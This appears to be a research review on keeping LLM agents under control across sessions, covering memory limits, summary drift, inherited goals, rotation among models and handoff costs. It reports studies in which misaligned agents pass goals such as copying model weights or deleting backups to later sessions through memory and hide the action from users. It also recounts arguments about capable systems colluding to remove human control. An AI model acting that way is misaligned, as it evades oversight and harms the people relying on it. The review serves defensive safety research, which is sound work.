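Whether a memory entry expires can depend on whether its age is counted from when it was written or when it was last retrieved. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes discarding an entry once its weight falls below a threshold. The weight is exp(-(t/η)^κ), where t is the time since the agent last retrieved the entry, η sets the speed of decay and κ sets the shape of the curve. With η = 10 sessions, κ = 1 and a threshold of 5%, an unused entry disappears after 30 sessions, but an entry the agent retrieves every 29 sessions never disappears. Counting from when the entry was written prevents this, unless the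 agent can copy the entry under a new date.

Even with a size cap, almost any memory store large enough to be useful has room for a one-sentence instruction. A cap also forces a choice about what to keep, and that choice can go wrong. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that if an agent keeps the entries that most improve its task scores, it may gradually drop safety rules, such as an instruction never to run a user's code outside a sandbox.

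Read-only memory stops one session from influencing the next through the memory store. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it this way to test coding agents in *MemDev-Bench*. They let the agent build up a memory on earlier tasks, then froze the store so that no test run could affect another. However, every later session reads the same frozen entries, so a wrong entry pushes all of these sessions in the same direction.

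If only people may write to the agent's memory, the agent's only remaining way to influence the entries is to persuade those people. Whoever maintains the memory will usually rely on the agent's reports of what happened, so a consistent slant in those reports can still end up in the entries.

Restricting memory to fixed fields reduces how much information an agent can pass to later sessions, but does not eliminate hidden messages. Ten fields with eight options each allow about a billion different records, but a later session can decode a plan from them only if it knows what the combinations mean. An agent can also enter a wrong value, which can mislead a later session without any shared code.

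In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied whether models preserve the source of a claim when they condense a conversation into memory. They wrote 350 pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, such as where the user lives, but in one the user states it and in the other it comes from a source with no authority to decide the matter, such as an outside report. They tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored some unauthorized claims as entries that implied more authority than their source had. The remaining combination avoided this only by storing none of the claims.

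Zhan and colleagues then had a program label each entry by whether its supporting message came from the user, the assistant or a tool. In a full run from conversation to action, the label reduced unauthorized actions from 16.9% to 0.0%. Success on legitimate tasks hardly changed, going from 39.7% to 40.0%. The entries were still free text, so the result supports adding a fixed field, but the experiment did not test replacing the text with fields.

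### Summaries of summaries

Memory can change an agent's behaviour even if no session has a hidden aim. One cause is repeatedly rewriting old notes to save space. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it update a set of lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds of updates, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles with these lessons in its context. When it drew its lessons from all the puzzles at once, its accuracy stayed at 100%. The solutions were correct in both cases, so the repeated rewriting had caused the drop in accuracy.

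Agents that control their own memory show a milder version of this pattern. Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent inspect, revise and delete its notes as it worked through a stream of puzzles, and measured its accuracy with four models:

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
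| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Memory helped all four models at first, but each later fell at least ten points below its peak. Zhang and colleagues found that the models grouped unrelated experiences together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. When the stream of tasks was narrow, the lessons also fitted the examples too closely. Storing the raw record of past attempts often worked as well as storing lessons. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. An agent that keeps the original records can recover a detail that a summary left out, but errors in an irreversible summary carry into the next one and should grow faster than the number of rewrites.

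These failures make an agent less competent, but there is little sign that they push it in any particular direction. Lost qualifications are more worrying because they may do so. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) and similar tests measure whether agents keep up with changing tools, while *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tracks individual statements as a model repeatedly extracts and merges them. The records drift on when events happen and whether they are planned, uncertain or done. In one case, a woman's plan to found an academy became a statement that she was already building it. When a model had to answer questions from a distorted entry instead of a correct one, its failure rate rose by 84 to 93 percentage points. In the academy example and in the tests by Zhan and colleagues, the rewritten entry claimed more than its source supported. If that tendency is general, an agent that often rewrites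 its memory will become steadily more certain of its plans and permissions.

### Habits that outlive their reasons

A memory that was accurate when the agent wrote it can also mislead if the world has since changed. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models do a task with a simple calendar, task list or mail service, and then a similar task after an unannounced change to the service. In one case, the name of the calendar's participant field changed from "attendees" to "guests". The agent could see the new name in the tool's definition, but it used the old one because that had worked before. The calendar accepted the request and stored an event with no participants, and the agent told the user that the event was scheduled.

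When the documentation did not explain what a value meant, agents with no experience of the service succeeded 63% of the time. Valid experience raised this to 100%, and outdated experience lowered it to 23%. Experienced agents had largely stopped checking the documentation, with at most 6% searching it before acting. In a related test where the final task depended on information from earlier ones, agents with outdated experience succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task but only 26% after ten.

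Agents carried their old habits into new sessions through memory files, retrieved notes and saved scripts, though these did less harm than a full conversation history. Telling agents the service had changed barely helped. Instructing them to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch raised success from 46% to 91% where the documentation was complete, but more than doubled the number of model calls.

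Other evidence is more mixed. In *ScrambleToolBench*, which changes a tool's commands during a task, persistent memory usually reduced the use of outdated commands. Outdated calls per task fell from 3.67 to 2.05 for Qwen 3.6 27B and from 0.93 to 0.44 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but rose from 2.38 to 2.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A memory that the agent keeps correcting can evidently help it adapt, but according to *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), an old preference can still sway an answer even when the agent knows about the newer one.

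Chen and colleagues found similar failures in software work. They examined failed attempts at tasks that the agent had always solved without memory, and identified 115 cases in which memory had visibly shaped the mistake. Most often, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong component. This kept happening even after it had found the right files.

### Bias that builds up

A general lesson stored in memory can affect everything an agent does, whereas an outdated workaround affects only one tool. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a customer-service agent that stored its past actions and the ratings customers gave them. Its behaviour was stable for the first 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds bring good ratings. By round 60 its safety score had fallen sharply. Nobody had given the agent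 a hidden goal. It remembered that one refund had earned a high rating, which was only a proxy for good service, and applied that lesson to every later customer.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 test cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, in which an agent's history favoured actions that had scored well but would harm the user or the business. Leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took these harmful actions in over 60% of cases. Without memory, none of the seven models took them in any case. Telling agents to treat memories as reference material reduced the average rate of unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4%. In a separate test, a coding agent drew lessons from three rounds of ordinary bug fixing. With those lessons in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%.

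Even true and harmless facts about a user can affect an agent's unrelated work. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored personal traits such as impatience or thrift and then gave the agent a professional task. If the stored trait was impatience, the agent might choose a quick check over a thorough one before a large change to a product catalogue. Across eight models, the agents moved between 38% and 83% of the critical settings to worse values, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. These are worst-case figures, because Dabas and colleagues selected the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible. But a trait in memory is present in every session, so it can bias them all slightly in the same direction, and those small biases accumulate over a long run.

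Not every bias spreads this way. *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tested whether an agent would pick up an evaluator's bias by reading stored answers that the evaluator had chosen partly for their length. An older DeepSeek model did, even though the store kept the answers in full. Summarizing the answers with a model weakened the effect by 84%, so lossy rewriting sometimes removes much of a bias. A newer DeepSeek model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no effect, and neither did any of 15 controlled runs with a bias towards citing authorities. The study was small, with only six evaluation tasks in its comparison of models.

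Lam and colleagues distinguish semantic drift, in which repeated summaries distort facts, from procedural drift, in which an agent reinforces poor ways of working. They recommend checking each new memory entry for consistency before storing it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) uses the term "skill shadowing" for reusing a stored procedure after conditions have changed. These conceptual frameworks help to organize the problem, but the evidence for its size comes from experiments like those of Zhang, Xu and Shao.

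### A goal that one session leaves for another

In all these cases the agent's memory changed its behaviour by accident. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (October 2026), Das, Tay and colleagues tested whether a misaligned agent would use memory to pass on a goal that it could not yet act on. They built 20 scenarios, each with two sessions. In the first session, a system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys the agent) made the agent misaligned, but it lacked the tool, permission or opportunity to act on its goal. In the second session the action was possible, and a new agent with a neutral prompt received an unrelated task. Only the persistent memory connected the two sessions.

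Half of the scenarios involved clearly harmful goals, such as copying the model's weights to an outside machine or deleting an organization's only off-site backup. The other half involved actions that were wrong in context, such as a bank's fraud agent reporting an innocent customer who had recently moved abroad. All the dangerous tools were inert and only recorded attempts to use them. A run counted as a success for the misaligned goal only if the first agent stored the goal and the second agent took the specific action.

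Das and colleagues tested 11 models, with the same model in both sessions and eight runs for each combination of model, scenario and prompt. One type of prompt stated the goal outright and could suggest carrying it into later sessions. The other described only what the agent valued and believed, with no instruction to pursue the goal or save anything. The pooled results leave out Claude Fable 5, because its provider's safety filters blocked 15 of the 20 scenarios:

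| First session's prompt | Runs in which the goal was carried through | Range across ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit goal | 58% | 21% to 85% |
| Values only | 18% | 4% to 62% |
| Neutral | 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate when the prompt gave an explicit goal, at 21%, and its rate was still 13% when the prompt gave only values. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate under both prompts. Clearly harmful goals succeeded less often than merely undesirable ones. The rates were 48% and 68% with explicit prompts, and 14% and 22% with values alone.

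The second agent did not reliably wait for an opportunity: it attempted the action in 72% of runs when the opportunity was present and in 32% when it was absent. When given explicit goals, the agent did not mention the action to the user in 53% of successful runs. The rate of concealment varied much more between scenarios than between models.

### A hundred sessions later, and with another model

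To test whether other work would dilute an inherited goal, Das and colleagues inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the first agent and the one that could act. The memory grew substantially in eight of the ten model-scenario pairs they tested, and in five of those eight the success rate stayed close to its maximum throughout. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 each stayed at nearly 100% in one scenario, although the memory had gained about 58 kilobytes of other notes.

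The three failures involved the three most harmful goals in this test. In one, the agent recognized the goal as malicious during an intervening session and added a warning to the memory. In another, the agent tested the instruction against its surroundings in the first intervening session and flagged it as suspicious. In the third, the agent never objected in the intervening sessions, but the success rate declined as other notes accumulated. The agent could add memory entries during these sessions but not delete any, so the test doesn't show how well a goal would survive expiry dates, a tight size cap or routine cleanup.

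Replacing the model between sessions did not reliably prevent goals from carrying over either. In half of the model pairs that Das and colleagues tried, the new model carried out the inherited goal at least as often as the model that wrote it would have. In the scenario about copying weights, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the goal in one of eight runs when it had written the memory itself, and in five of eight when the weaker GPT-5 Mini had. It closed a colleague's unfinished work in two of eight runs when using its own memory, and in all eight when using memory written by Gemini 3.6 Flash. A model that seldom records such a goal may still act on one it finds in memory.

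### Taking the memory tool away

The most drastic limit is to have no memory at all. Das and colleagues removed the memory tool and every mention of memory, but let files persist between sessions, as they do on most working computers. They compared this with two other conditions on a matched set of 156 pairs of model and scenario:

| Defence | Runs in which the goal was carried through |
|---|---|
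| None | 71% |
| A second model screens each entry | 34% |
| No memory tool | 11% |

Removing the tool therefore worked much better than screening. Screening was also less effective against undesirable goals, which were less obvious than harmful ones. Across all scenarios, it reduced success from 48% to 14% for harmful goals but only from 68% to 40% for undesirable ones.

Without the tool, the first agent wrote its goal to a file in 74% of sessions. Such a file is an environment note, which is anything an agent leaves in files, tools or the world that a later instance can read. Agents had already used a software registry this way in a real incident in July 2026. The second agent usually did not pick up the goal, because it had to come across the file and open it during other work, whereas the software loads a memory automatically. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the goal to a file in all 20 scenarios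 but acted on it in only six. Claude Haiku 4.5 had acted on the goal in 15 scenarios with memory, but did so in none of them without it. Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on the goal in only one fewer scenario than it had with memory.

The 11% may understate the risk because Das and colleagues used an automated search to find a first-session prompt that worked well with the memory tool, but did not repeat the search for agents that had only files. The figure also depends on how likely a later session is to open the right file. An agent that has to read every note in a project before starting would lose much of this protection.

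### What an induced goal can show

These percentages do not estimate how often ordinary agents pass on harmful goals, because Das and colleagues chose prompts that produced the behaviour and built each second session to include an opportunity to pursue the goal. In the neutral control, with the same tasks and tools, no model ever pursued it. A model that acquired a bad goal in training might also behave differently from one that received it in a prompt, perhaps being less willing to write the goal down or better at judging when to act. The values-only prompts come closer to such a case, since the agent had to work out what to do and how to pass it on, but they were also found through a search.

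The second session is more informative about ordinary models, because its agent had its usual training and a neutral prompt. It often followed the instructions in memory. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often a misaligned agent would leave a bad entry, but it shows that a model in normal use can act on one. The same weakness would matter if the entry came from a faulty summary, as in the tests by Zhan and colleagues.

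Das and colleagues doubt that tracing a memory entry's origin would help much, since the writer is an agent that the system trusts. A rule that nothing an agent writes may authorize an action would cover this case, but it would also weaken many useful notes. They favour checking, when the agent is about to act, whether the current task justifies the action. They did not test either approach.

### What memory adds to the work

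How much these limits reduce an agent's performance depends on how much memory helps it. Chen and colleagues measured this with Claude Code, a coding agent, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On 133 tasks that it usually failed, the agent solved 35.3% without memory and 42.6% with the best of five memory systems. On 50 tasks that it usually solved, the average success rate was 94.0% without memory and about 93.5% with memory when the history included unrelated work.

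Other tests found larger effects. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026) covers agents that operate a phone. When one agent lost its long-term memory, the share of tasks it completed within three attempts fell from 45.0% to 25.0%. In *HyMem* (2026), an agent that could no longer keep a structured record of its goals and progress scored 9.0 percentage points lower on a test of difficult research questions and 18.6 points lower on GAIA, a test of general assistants. That record carried information across context refreshes within one long task, so the result is also relevant to how much frequent resets reduce performance. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) examined a second model that advises an agent during customer-service tasks. Without a store of facts and unfinished goals, its advice was less reliable, and on airline tasks the advice did more harm than good.

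Agents that can't remember earlier sessions almost always fail at some tasks. When Xu and colleagues wrote follow-up requests that referred to something from an earlier task, such as a named group of coworkers, agents with no record of that task succeeded only 3% to 10% of the time.

Milder limits reduce performance less, though researchers have measured few of them directly. Chen and colleagues found gains from a memory store that was read-only during the final task, so freezing a memory can preserve its value as long as the project stays much the same. Capping the size of the memory can also do little harm. In one of the puzzle tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that could keep at most 50 or 100 raw records did at least as well as both agents with no memory and agents that had to summarize everything.

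The case for expiry dates depends on how quickly entries go out of date. Under incomplete documentation, Xu and colleagues measured success rates of 100% with valid experience, 23% with outdated experience and 63% with none. At those rates, keeping old entries helps until about 48% of them are out of date. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeed at least 88% of the time, and the threshold falls to a quarter or less. A developer who documents tools well can therefore let memories expire much sooner.

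Entries written by people take time to produce but may be better. Xu and colleagues replaced an agent's own history with one they had written, which included a step that checked the result. After a silent change to the service, agents with this history succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that relied on their own. The agents with the written history copied its outdated call, but they also copied the check. When the researchers left the check out, success fell to 58%.

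## Rotating the work among different models

Resets and memory limits leave the model's weights unchanged, so the same habits return in every session. Rotation gives successive steps to models with different training, so each model's habits affect only part of the work. Suppose a coding agent must repeatedly choose between asking for wider file permissions and managing with the ones it has. If one model makes every choice and leans slightly towards asking, the agent's permissions keep growing. If three models take turns and only one has that tendency, the permissions grow about a third as much, and a model with the opposite tendency would cancel some of that growth.

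Rotation works to the extent that the models' leans are independent. Treat each model's lean on a given kind of decision as a fixed number, positive or negative, and let r be the correlation between two models' leans across many kinds of decision. If K models share the steps equally, the typical push that accumulates over a long task is

√( r + (1-r) / K )

times what one model would produce alone, by the same arithmetic as in the random walk. With r = 0, three models leave 58% of the push and ten leave 32%. If r is above zero, the fraction never falls below √r, however many models join.

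The formula does not depend on the order of the steps, so three models that each work through one block of a thousand steps produce the same total push as three that swap after every step. But frequent swaps keep the agent from going as far in one direction along the way, which matters if some of the damage is irreversible.

### How alike the errors of different models are

The closest measurements of r come from tests in which many models answer the same questions. If two models make the same mistake, swapping one for the other at that point would not have prevented it.

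*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard (33% by chance) and 42% of the time on the second (13% by chance). Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. On the first leaderboard, a shared developer added about two percentage points of agreement, while a one-standard-deviation rise in one model's accuracy added more than five. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

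Newer models also tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The errors of ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models had an average correlation of only 0.21.

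Other kinds of task give similar or higher figures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The errors also pointed in the same direction, which is what makes a push accumulate. For rough estimates of unknown quantities, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same small model and 0.59 between answers from different models. At a correlation of 0.59, 30 answers from different models carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

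Putting these correlations into the formula gives a rough idea of what rotation could achieve:

| Source of the correlation | r | Push left with three models | Push left with any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 69% | at least 46% |
| Three leading models as judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 84% | at least 75% |
| Small models making estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 0.59 | 85% | at least 77% |
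| Forecasts (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 92% | at least 88% |

If leading models' leans are as similar as their errors in judging answers, rotating three of them removes only about a sixth of the accumulated push. This assumption is very uncertain. Models can err together because a question is hard or its answer key is wrong, and neither would give them a common lean towards asking for permissions. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, using the errors of the open-weight judges, the correlation among leading models barely changed on their main test. But a wrong answer to a test question is very different from a habit in open-ended work, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

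Average correlations between pairs of models can also hide the most important cases, in which every model in the rotation makes the same mistake. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The observed figure is imprecise because it rests on just 17 problems, but it suggests that adding models does not eliminate some shared failures.

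### Choosing models that really differ

Using models from different developers provides little assurance that they are independent. On a mixed set of questions, Chen found an average correlation of 0.46 between models from different families and 0.53 within families. In a comparison of six leading judges, Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 across developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

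A developer could instead measure how different the candidates are. Tieman and Markou (2026) did this with a file compressor in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. Two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than separately, so the saving shows how alike they are. The researchers compared 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts, correcting for how often each character occurred. They then checked how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. Agreement beyond chance was about half as large among the most different pairs as among the most similar ones. Comparing the responses' meanings did not predict this agreement. The relationship between compression-based difference and shared errors is modest, and even the most different pairs agreed more often than chance would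 predict.

Mixing strong and weak models lowers the correlation much further. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of only 0.07 between a leading judge and a small open-weight one. Alternating between two models with this correlation would leave 73% of the push, close to the 71% left by two fully independent models. But the small judges were right only about two-thirds of the time, so half of the steps would go to a much less capable model.

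### Could different models conspire?

The steps discussed so far agree by accident, but a capable model with a goal of its own might also deliberately cooperate with the other models in the rotation. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay adapted from a section of his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the researcher Eric Drexler argues that developers can readily prevent this.

Drexler imagines a group of question-answering systems, each of which may be far more capable than people and none of which anyone has to trust. Some propose plans, others look for flaws in them, and people choose. To deceive the people, the systems would have to collude, and a single critic that reports the flaw could ruin the attempt. Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion fragile. Rotation supplies some of them only in part:

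| Condition that disrupts collusion | Whether rotation provides it |
|---|---|
| Many participants | Only as many as there are models in the rotation |
| One defector is enough to spoil the scheme | Only if each model has to check and report on earlier work |
| Different histories and opposed objectives | Different training, but usually the same objective |
| Few channels of communication | Only if the handoff is small |
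| Single decisions that the others can barely observe | No, because each model sees the results of earlier steps |
| Little shared knowledge of the situation | Only if each model learns no more than its step requires |

Drexler thinks these conditions impose little burden because developers have other reasons to want them. Competing proposals improve quality, independent critics catch errors, and a fixed model that answers each question without a history gives stable results.

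A commenter on an earlier presentation of the argument gave what they called the standard reply: if twenty systems much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, people should not expect to be able to make them betray one another. Each system could model how the others are likely to reason, and cooperate if it expects enough cooperation in return. Even two systems with unrelated goals might both prefer to remove human control and toss a coin for what remains, rather than let people keep deciding whether to switch them off. When someone suggested giving some of the systems the job of defeating the others, the commenter answered that only exactly opposed goals would reliably prevent a bargain, and that current training does not give developers nearly that much control over goals.

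Drexler considered this too vague to justify dismissing a family of designs. He described his case as "a there-exists argument against a for-all proposition," meaning that some arrangements of systems would resist collusion, so collusion is not inevitable. The commenter granted that some set of twenty systems must contain a defector, but doubted that training would produce a useful one.

Drexler's argument requires developers to control what each system sees and whom it can reach, at least one system to expose deception as assigned, and people to recognize a valid warning. The reply requires systems with goals that extend beyond the end of their task, since otherwise they have nothing to bargain over. Each system must also be able to predict the others well enough to rely on them, and must expect the bargain to serve its goals better than exposing it would. If a system's only goal is its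 score on the current task, as with BoMAI, the reply no longer holds. If systems can predict one another's choices without exchanging messages, blocking communication between them is not enough.

Another commenter accepted Drexler's argument for large, carefully designed groups but expected two very capable systems in an unconstrained contest to end up colluding. A rotation of two or three models that all see the same files is closer to the second case. It still improves on using copies of one model, which Drexler concedes will always give identical and potentially deceptive answers to identical inputs.

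### Taking over another model's drift

A model can continue its predecessor's course without any agreement between them, by following the example in its context. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this with a simulated investment fund. The agent's goal, set in the system prompt, was to maximize profit. It also received stakeholder messages and news items that encouraged it to favour low-emission companies instead, and the simulation made the two aims incompatible. Menon and colleagues scored drift from 0 to 1. If the fund has invested its whole budget, the score is the share of money in stocks that serve the wrong goal.

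GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, drifted under this pressure. The newer models they tested showed practically no drift over 30 steps when they ran the fund from the start. Menon and colleagues then gave each newer model the full record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let it manage the fund for ten more steps:

| Model taking over | What happened |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Took up the drift and generally increased it |
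| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Took up the drift and generally increased it |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | Usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it |
| GPT-5-mini | Recovered consistently |
| GPT-5.1 | Recovered consistently |

Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore behaved worse after inheriting another model's work than they did alone. The context carried GPT-4o-mini's drift over to the new model, as a memory store often carried a goal between models in Das and colleagues' tests. Replacing the model should have ended the drift if it had come from GPT-4o-mini's weights. Recovery also depended on clear instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve the goal.

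In a second takeover test, the system prompt told the agent to minimize emissions for 32 steps and then to maximize profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the first phase and ten steps of the second before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reduced the drift to zero within ten steps. Most of the others recognized the new goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but kept the environmental stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought. The old goal thus still partly shaped the portfolio, which a model would have inherited even if it had never seen the record. Most models drifted less when the first phase lasted 16 steps.

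Menon and colleagues also ran a goal-reversal test, in which they kept the same model but changed its instruction. After a model had spent 15 steps maximizing profit, they rewrote the system prompt to demand low emissions, left the rest of the context in place and let the model continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept to the old goal, which suggests that their history of pursuing it outweighed the explicit new instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably switched at once.

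A model's general tendency to obey the system prompt over the user did not predict how well it resisted inherited drift. Qwen3-235B ranked just behind the two GPT models at obeying the system prompt but was among the worst at recovering. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user when the two conflicted, yet it switched goals promptly in the reversal test. A developer choosing models for a rotation would therefore have to test directly how each one behaves when it takes over another model's work.

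The effect was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones despite pressure to rank them by medical need. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini there, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably in the basic test, and only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully in the planned-change test. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than running a portfolio. Both simulations involve only two competing goals, the basic fund test used one drifting record, and developers have since released stronger models. Even so, the results show that the success of rotation can depend on the handoff, because a new model that receives the full record may continue the previous model's drift.

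### Traits that pass through training

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) suggests that one model can pass traits to another through data that never mentions them. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student came to prefer owls too, and the same method could transmit misaligned behaviour. It worked only when teacher and student shared the same base model, the trained network from which developers make more specialized versions.

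It is still unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method of further training that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added weights. According to Nature Asia, which reported on the version of the study published in *Nature*, the mechanism is still unclear and the traits studied were simple.

These findings apply only indirectly to rotation, because the student acquires the trait when training on the teacher's output changes its weights. In a rotation, the next model reads the previous model's work, but its weights don't change. A plain list of numbers in a file therefore cannot affect it this way, though text in its context can still influence it in other ways. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) distinguishes misalignment that spreads as agents interact from misalignment that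 passes from teacher to student in training. It also cites work that extends the idea to prompts, where biases spread between agents without access to their weights.

Subliminal learning matters more when developers choose and update the models in a rotation. If a company trains its next model on logs of its agents' work, a trait of those agents could pass into the new model and return to the rotation with it. The risk is highest between products built on the same base model. Using models with different bases blocks this route, though they can still learn the same habits from similar training text.

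### What each handoff costs

A safe handoff would pass on very little, but the next model needs to know something about the work so far. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, measured this trade-off in 58,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests for checking fixes. They used a weak and a strong model from each of two families: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol. One model started the task and the other took over at one of seven points. The second model always received the files as the first had left them. Depending on the run, it also received the full record of the work, a summary, or nothing else.

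The table gives the share of the quality gap each method recovered. A score of 0% means the pair solved no more tasks than the weak model alone, and 100% means it solved as many as the strong model.

| Handoff | What the new model receives besides the files | Claude pair | GPT pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak to strong | Full record | 47% | 36% |
| Weak to strong | Summary by the weak model | 60% | 40% |
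| Weak to strong | Summary by the strong model | 49% | 40% |
| Weak to strong | No record | 64% | 84% |
| Strong to weak | Full record | 50% | 79% |
| Strong to weak | Summary by the strong model | 56% | 72% |
| Strong to weak | Summary by the weak model | 42% | 75% |
| Strong to weak | No record | 28% | 53% |

A strong model that took over from a weak one did best without the record. This suits the safety aim, because dropping the record also removes the context that carried the drift in the investment test. The strong model still did worse than when it started the task itself. It had not seen the record, so the most likely explanation is that the weak model's changes to the files had already led the work astray. For the Claude pair, a run with the full record cost $1.61 on average. Discarding the weak model's work and having the strong model start again cost $0.90 and solved more tasks.

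The record helped when work passed from the strong model to the weak one, because the weak model could build on the strong one's reasoning. Without that reasoning, the weak model lost 22 points of the gap in the Claude pair and 26 in the GPT pair. In a rotation that alternates between the two models, work passes from strong to weak as often as from weak to strong. The developer could drop the record when the strong model takes over and keep it when the weak model does, but the strong model's plans would then shape the weak model's steps too.

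Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBaton*, found the same asymmetry with models from different developers. When Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough for a workstation, handed difficult software tasks to the stronger Kimi K3 three-quarters of the way through, the pair solved 37% of them. They solved 50% when the record was in a log file that Kimi K3 could consult, instead of in its context. Kimi K3 alone solved 73%. Handing tasks from Kimi K3 to Qwen a little before halfway kept accuracy at 73% and cut the cost by 62%.

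AgentBaton is a small detector that monitors a strong model's work and decides when a cheaper one can take over. Across 11 pairs of models, it reduced costs by an average of 65.9% with little loss of accuracy. Strong models were unreliable when asked to make this decision themselves. Given a prompt that described when to hand over, Kimi K3 never did so in 113 tasks and GLM-5.3 did so in six. A developer who wants a rotation would therefore do better to impose it from outside the model.

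AgentBaton's savings come from a single handoff, usually after the strong model has done substantial work and narrowed down what remains. Li and colleagues warn that frequent switching could let errors accumulate, with the strong model repeatedly working to recover from them. Neither they nor Ganz and colleagues tested repeated rotation. Both also paired strong models with weaker ones, so their results provide little evidence about swaps between equally capable models, which might cost less. But Hossain and colleagues found that equally capable top models made the most similar errors, while the mixed pairs with nearly independent errors had the widest gaps in ability. The handoff that saves the most money also leaves the strong model to make the main decisions, so its biases still set the direction of the work.

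## Randomizing the objective from step to step

A rotation usually gives every model the same objective, so a step that exploits a flaw in the proxy stays attractive to each model in turn. A developer can instead keep the model and draw a new objective at random before each step. This can mean three quite different things, illustrated here with the coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software:

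| What the developer draws | Example |
|---|---|
| Unrelated goals | Shorten the code at one step, translate the manual at the next |
| Weights on several goals | Count speed heavily at one step and readability heavily at the next |
| One of several proxies for the same goal | Score one step by outages, the next by simulation tests and the next by an engineer's review |

Economists have studied pay schemes that put random weights on a worker's tasks. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models a worker who has two tasks and alone knows which is easier. Under a transparent scheme, the worker is tempted to concentrate on the easier task. Hiding which task will pay more reduces this gaming if the worker is risk-averse, but it also makes the worker bear more risk.

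That result depends on risk aversion. If each step's objective is drawn at random and hidden from the agent, an AI agent that maximizes its expected score would maximize the average of the possible objectives at every step. To make the agent pursue different objectives at different steps, the developer has to reveal each objective before the agent acts.

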